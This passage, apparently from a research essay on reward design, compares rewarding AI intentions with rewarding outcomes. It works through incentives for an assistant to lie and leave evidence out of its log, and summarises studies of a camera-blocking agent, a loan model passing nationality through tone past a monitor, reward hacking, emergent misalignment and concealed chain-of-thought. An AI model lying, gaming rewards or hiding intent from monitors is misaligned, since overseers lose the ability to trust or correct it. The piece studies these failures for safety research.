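None of these studies trained a reward model on pairs with equal outcomes and different intentions, though such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could write several hundred scenarios like the purchase example, each in four versions that combine an honest mistake or a lie with a good or bad result. The report would be the same in all four versions, and the record would show which figure the assistant had taken from the spreadsheet.

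Several judges would compare each pair of versions. The researchers would keep some scenarios out of the training data, including all those from one field, such as medicine, to test whether a reward model had learned more than the wording of particular stories. They would then train four reward models on equal numbers of comparisons.

| Reward model | Input | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | The result | All kinds of pairs |
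| Ordinary data | The full record | Pairs in which honest assistants usually get good results |
| Matched data | The full record | Many pairs with equal results and different intentions |
| Intention removed | The record without the facts that reveal intention | The same pairs as for matched data |

The outcome-only model is the baseline, because it has to predict 50% whenever the results are equal. The last model tests whether the stories about lies and those about mistakes differ in some incidental way, such as length. If it predicts the judges' choices on equal-result pairs better than chance, they do, and the researchers need to rewrite the stories.

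Accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that scored every lie a thousand points lower would get the same accuracy as one that matched people's actual preferences. The average loss is better. Suppose 85% of judges prefer the honest mistake when the results are equal. The baseline loss is 0.693, and the lowest possible loss is:

−0.85 log 0.85 − 0.15 log 0.15 ≈ 0.423

The researchers could then report what share of this gap a model closes:

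share of the gap closed = (0.693 − model's loss) / (0.693 − 0.423)

A loss of 0.50 would close about 71% of the gap. A model that gave honesty far too much weight could have a loss above 0.693, which would make the share of the gap closed negative.

Measuring how a reward model weighs intention against outcome requires a separate test. Suppose 85% of judges prefer the honest assistant when the results are equal, and 60% prefer the good result when the intentions are equal. On the Bradley–Terry scale, honesty is worth log(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73 points and a good result log(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41 points. If the two effects add up, an honest assistant with a bad result should score about 1.33 points higher than a lying one with a good result, and 79% of judges should prefer it. Researchers could compare this prediction with the preferences of both the judges and the reward model. If the judges themselves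 depart from 79%, the value of honesty depends on the result, and the reward model should learn that too.

The ratio of the two effects, here about 4.3, could also be used for comparisons with existing reward models, because raw differences depend on each model's scale. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, the average gap between paired texts was 0.002 points for one reward model and about 27 for another.

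Finally, the researchers could present each test scenario in two forms, one that states what the assistant knew and one that includes only log entries from which a careful reader could infer it. If the reward model penalised lies only in the first form, it would have learned to respond to statements about intention but not to infer intention from a log.

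## Training a system on rewards for how it acted

A test on matched pairs uses fixed records, but in training the policy produces the records. If the reward depends on intention, the policy can increase its reward by behaving better or by leaving less evidence of bad behaviour.

Suppose the assistant in purchase C earns 1 point if the manager approves the purchase and loses 5 if the reward model detects a lie. As before, the manager approves 90% of the time when the assistant gives an inflated figure and 50% of the time when it gives the true one.

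| What the assistant does | Chance that the reward model detects a lie | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true figure | 0% | 0.50 |
| Lies, and the log shows the true figure in use | 60% | −2.10 |
| Lies, and the log leaves the true figure out | 5% | 0.65 |

An assistant that starts in the second row gains reward by becoming honest, but gains more by recording less in its log. Honesty earns the most only if the reward model detects more than 8% of the lies that leave no trace in the log. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to 4%, but also doubles the reward an honest assistant loses whenever the reward model classifies a misreading as a lie.

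### Duties and consequences in a repeated game

The simplest way to reward conduct is to write the rule as a formula, without a reward model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The model saw each player's previous move, and its main opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

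The researchers compared four rewards:

- Game: the model's own points.
- Duty: −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Consequences: both players' points added together.
- Game plus duty: the model's own points, minus 3 for the same violation.

The table shows what each move earns if the opponent repeats its previous move.

| Opponent's move | Model's move | Game | Duty | Consequences | Game plus duty |
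|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the game reward, the model learned to defect. With the duty reward, it avoided defecting against a cooperator almost 100% of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the duty reward doesn't distinguish between the two replies to a defector. The consequence reward led to mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time but still followed the rule against defecting against a cooperator.

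Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The duty-trained models almost always kept to their rule. The models trained on consequences cooperated regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where defecting was sometimes necessary for the highest joint score. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating also maximises the joint score, so the models could have learned either rule from their training, as with colour and size in the coloured cubes.

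*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the models generalise. The duty reward also depends only on moves, so a model that misread the opponent's last move would lose the same 3 points as one that deliberately exploited a cooperator.

### Rewards for actions and rewards for reasoning

To reward something closer to motives, developers can score the reasons a model writes. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared the two approaches in the same repeated game:

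action condition: reward = game reward + 0.5 × duty reward

reasoning condition: reward = game reward + 0.5 × reasoning score

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning from 0 to 4. The score depended partly on whether the reasoning was consistent with duty-based ethics and supported the chosen action.

Singh then gave the models short stories with four possible choices. Each choice was rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness, with lower scores being more ethical. The models chose once under normal conditions and again under prompts that told them to adopt a persona with little regard for morality. The main experiment used Gemma-2-27B, 205 stories and five training runs per condition. All three kinds of training in the table included such personas in a quarter of the episodes.

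| Training | Score under normal conditions | Average increase under the personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward from 0 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Reward for actions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Reward for reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The random reward made almost no difference, so practice with the personas doesn't explain the improvement. In an earlier comparison with 30 stories and no personas in training, the two moral rewards produced nearly equal increases of 0.032 and 0.031.

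It is less clear why the reward for actions worked. The model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, and only 10 of 3,040 attempts would have earned a positive action reward. Singh accepts that a property of rare rewards unrelated to morality might have contributed.

A bigger problem is that Singh didn't validate the reasoning judge against human moral judgements, so the model may have learned what Claude rates highly, including particular phrases. The ratings of the stories came from a single research group, which didn't measure agreement between raters. The training improved the model's choices by one standard, but in the earlier comparison both moral rewards lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 78.0% to 66.5% on 200 questions from ETHICS, which does have human labels.

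The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, may have learned to write moral reasoning without acting on it, which is how Singh interprets its results. The judge gave it almost the same reasoning score every time, and it resisted the personas less well than with a reward for actions (an increase of 0.057 compared with 0.037). The gap shrank at 9 billion parameters and disappeared at 27 billion, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

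### Approving a step before its results are known

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it. A policy can therefore learn a sequence of harmless-looking steps that together produce a high score in a way nobody wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this connection. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it changes what each action tries to maximise:

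ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action led to. Later rewards never count towards the action either. Luck therefore can't change the approval, so it comes close to Baron and Hershey's idea of judging a decision by what was known at the time.

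In one test, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole. It would earn 0.90 points by the intended route if that took 10 steps, and 1.70 points by blocking the camera if that took 30. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera.

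The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Blocking the camera earned no reward at that step, and the researchers had calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended. When they added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to finish the task, but within a range of steps it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

A second test is closer to the less detailed log in the purchase example. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In these artificial data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

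Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but still used nationality. It described the same finances more critically for some nationalities than for others, and its later decisions followed that tone. Switching only the nationality sharply reduced this model's performance but made no difference to the MONA model's.

The MONA model earned less reward, roughly the most that was possible without using nationality. Developers would want that result in this task, but in other tasks the lower reward could reflect worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think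 the risks it guards against are still limited.

The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of a model finished the task, and the result served as the approval. The trained model learned to pass on nationality again, this time to the fixed copy. Step labels based on rollouts have the same weakness.

This conflicts with the case for hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues improved a shopping chatbot by letting customers see how their purchases turned out before they judged the chatbot, while Farquhar and colleagues argue that judgements based on later results are dangerous for very capable systems. Hindsight feedback addresses faults such as a false claim about a product, which takes one step and which MONA can't prevent if the overseer believes it. MONA addresses faults that take several steps, such as blocking a camera, which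 a judge who sees only the final score would reward. MONA still leaves the system with an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Identical behaviour with different meanings

What a model learns from an action can also depend on why the model appears to be taking it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

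Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code in examples where users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers' explanation was that a helpful assistant might write such code for a teacher, whereas slipping it in unasked suggests malice. The two sets of examples resemble a matched pair with the same actions but different intentions.

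Later results make the contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, with a mention of preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) accepts that intent is what needs explaining, but in its own tests the unrequested code didn't consistently produce more misalignment than the teaching version.

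Anthropic has applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. Some models learn to exploit flaws in the tests that score their code, and this too can lead to wider misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that training with prompts that presented such exploits as acceptable greatly reduced the wider misalignment. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe the method's use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

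Permitting an exploit can also confine it to the situations the permission covers. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models received a prompt that pointed out a loophole in an arithmetic task. They used the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts during training, but hardly ever once the researchers removed the prompt.

Any unusual prompt might have this effect, regardless of its meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this with four instructions unrelated to exploiting tests, and they worked much worse than instructions that encouraged such exploits. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Riché and Warncke (2026), who attribute part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. It also cites Wong and colleagues (2026), who found only partial protection against exploits in reinforcement learning.

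Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation with lies by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that told it to do so. Under that same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions when the training answers came from another model, and still did so for 11.6% when they came from GPT-4.1 itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. With GPT-4.1's own answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect.

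Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different data and models, and that the measured rates change considerably with the judge and the threshold. Most of these experiments also trained models on examples instead of rewards. Still, they suggest that when a reward model gives a permitted exploit and a forbidden one the same score, the policy may learn different things from each, because its instructions affect what it learns.

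### Whether graders should read the reasoning

A reward model could separate purchases B and C more easily if it could read the assistant's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. In C, the assistant might write there that the true figure was lower. But a reward that penalises visible bad intentions can teach a system to conceal them.

In one run of the loan test, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. A model can therefore produce a misleading record even without a penalty for honesty.

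OpenAI's policy is to keep its graders from scoring the chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning, so that people and monitoring programs can still learn from it. The company found that it had accidentally broken this policy while training several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage. According to the review, Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

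OpenAI's two main arguments were that graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders without it, and that a measure of how much monitors can learn from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, 15 attempts in a million would be affected. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect so small an effect, but the training is so large that the model might still learn to leave such statements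 out. Redwood Research considers this plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

Training can affect a model's reasoning even when graders don't see it. Redwood Research notes that rewards for final answers can change the reasoning, and that new models may pick up misleading habits from the outputs of older ones.

Singh's reasoning reward takes the opposite approach and has the judge score the model's written reasons directly. This may be reasonable for an explanation that users will read. But if developers train on the chain of thought, they can no longer treat it as independent evidence of what the system intended. Leaving it out of the reward avoids this problem, but then the reward model can't use the part of the record most likely to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

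### A separate reward for admitting it

Developers could instead ask the system about its conduct afterwards and reward the answer separately. Willison (2026) quotes Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar of OpenAI on this idea, which they call a confession. The model first does its task and earns the usual reward. It then writes a second output, "rewarded solely for honesty", and keeps the first reward even if it admits to having misbehaved:

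total reward = reward for the task + reward for an honest confession

Without the penalty for lying, the lie in purchase C earns 0.9 points on average and the true figure earns 0.5. Suppose a confession earns 1 point if the grader judges it to be honest, and the grader detects 20% of false denials.

| What the assistant does | Task | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and admits it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
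| Lies and denies it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Reports the true figure and says so | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Admitting the lie earns more reward on average than denying it, as long as the grader detects some false denials. The players in the wheel-of-fortune game, who usually misstated their choices, had no such incentive.

But the assistant still gets the most reward by lying. The confession reward makes it more open about its conduct but doesn't improve that conduct. If developers took away the task reward whenever the assistant confessed to lying, it would again have a reason to deny it. They could safely use confessions to measure how often a system lies, or to find and fix the tasks that reward lying.

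Barak and colleagues argue that an honesty reward is harder to exploit than an ordinary task reward, and they hypothesize that it will teach models to confess as honestly as possible. In the purchase example, however, the grader could mistake a false confession for an honest one. An assistant that lied could admit that the figure was wrong but claim to have misread the spreadsheet. To reject that claim, the grader has to tell C from B, which is the problem the confession was supposed to solve. Developers could train the confessions on cases where they already know what the assistant believed, for instance because they changed the spreadsheet between two reruns. They would then rely on the assistant also confessing honestly in cases that nobody can check.
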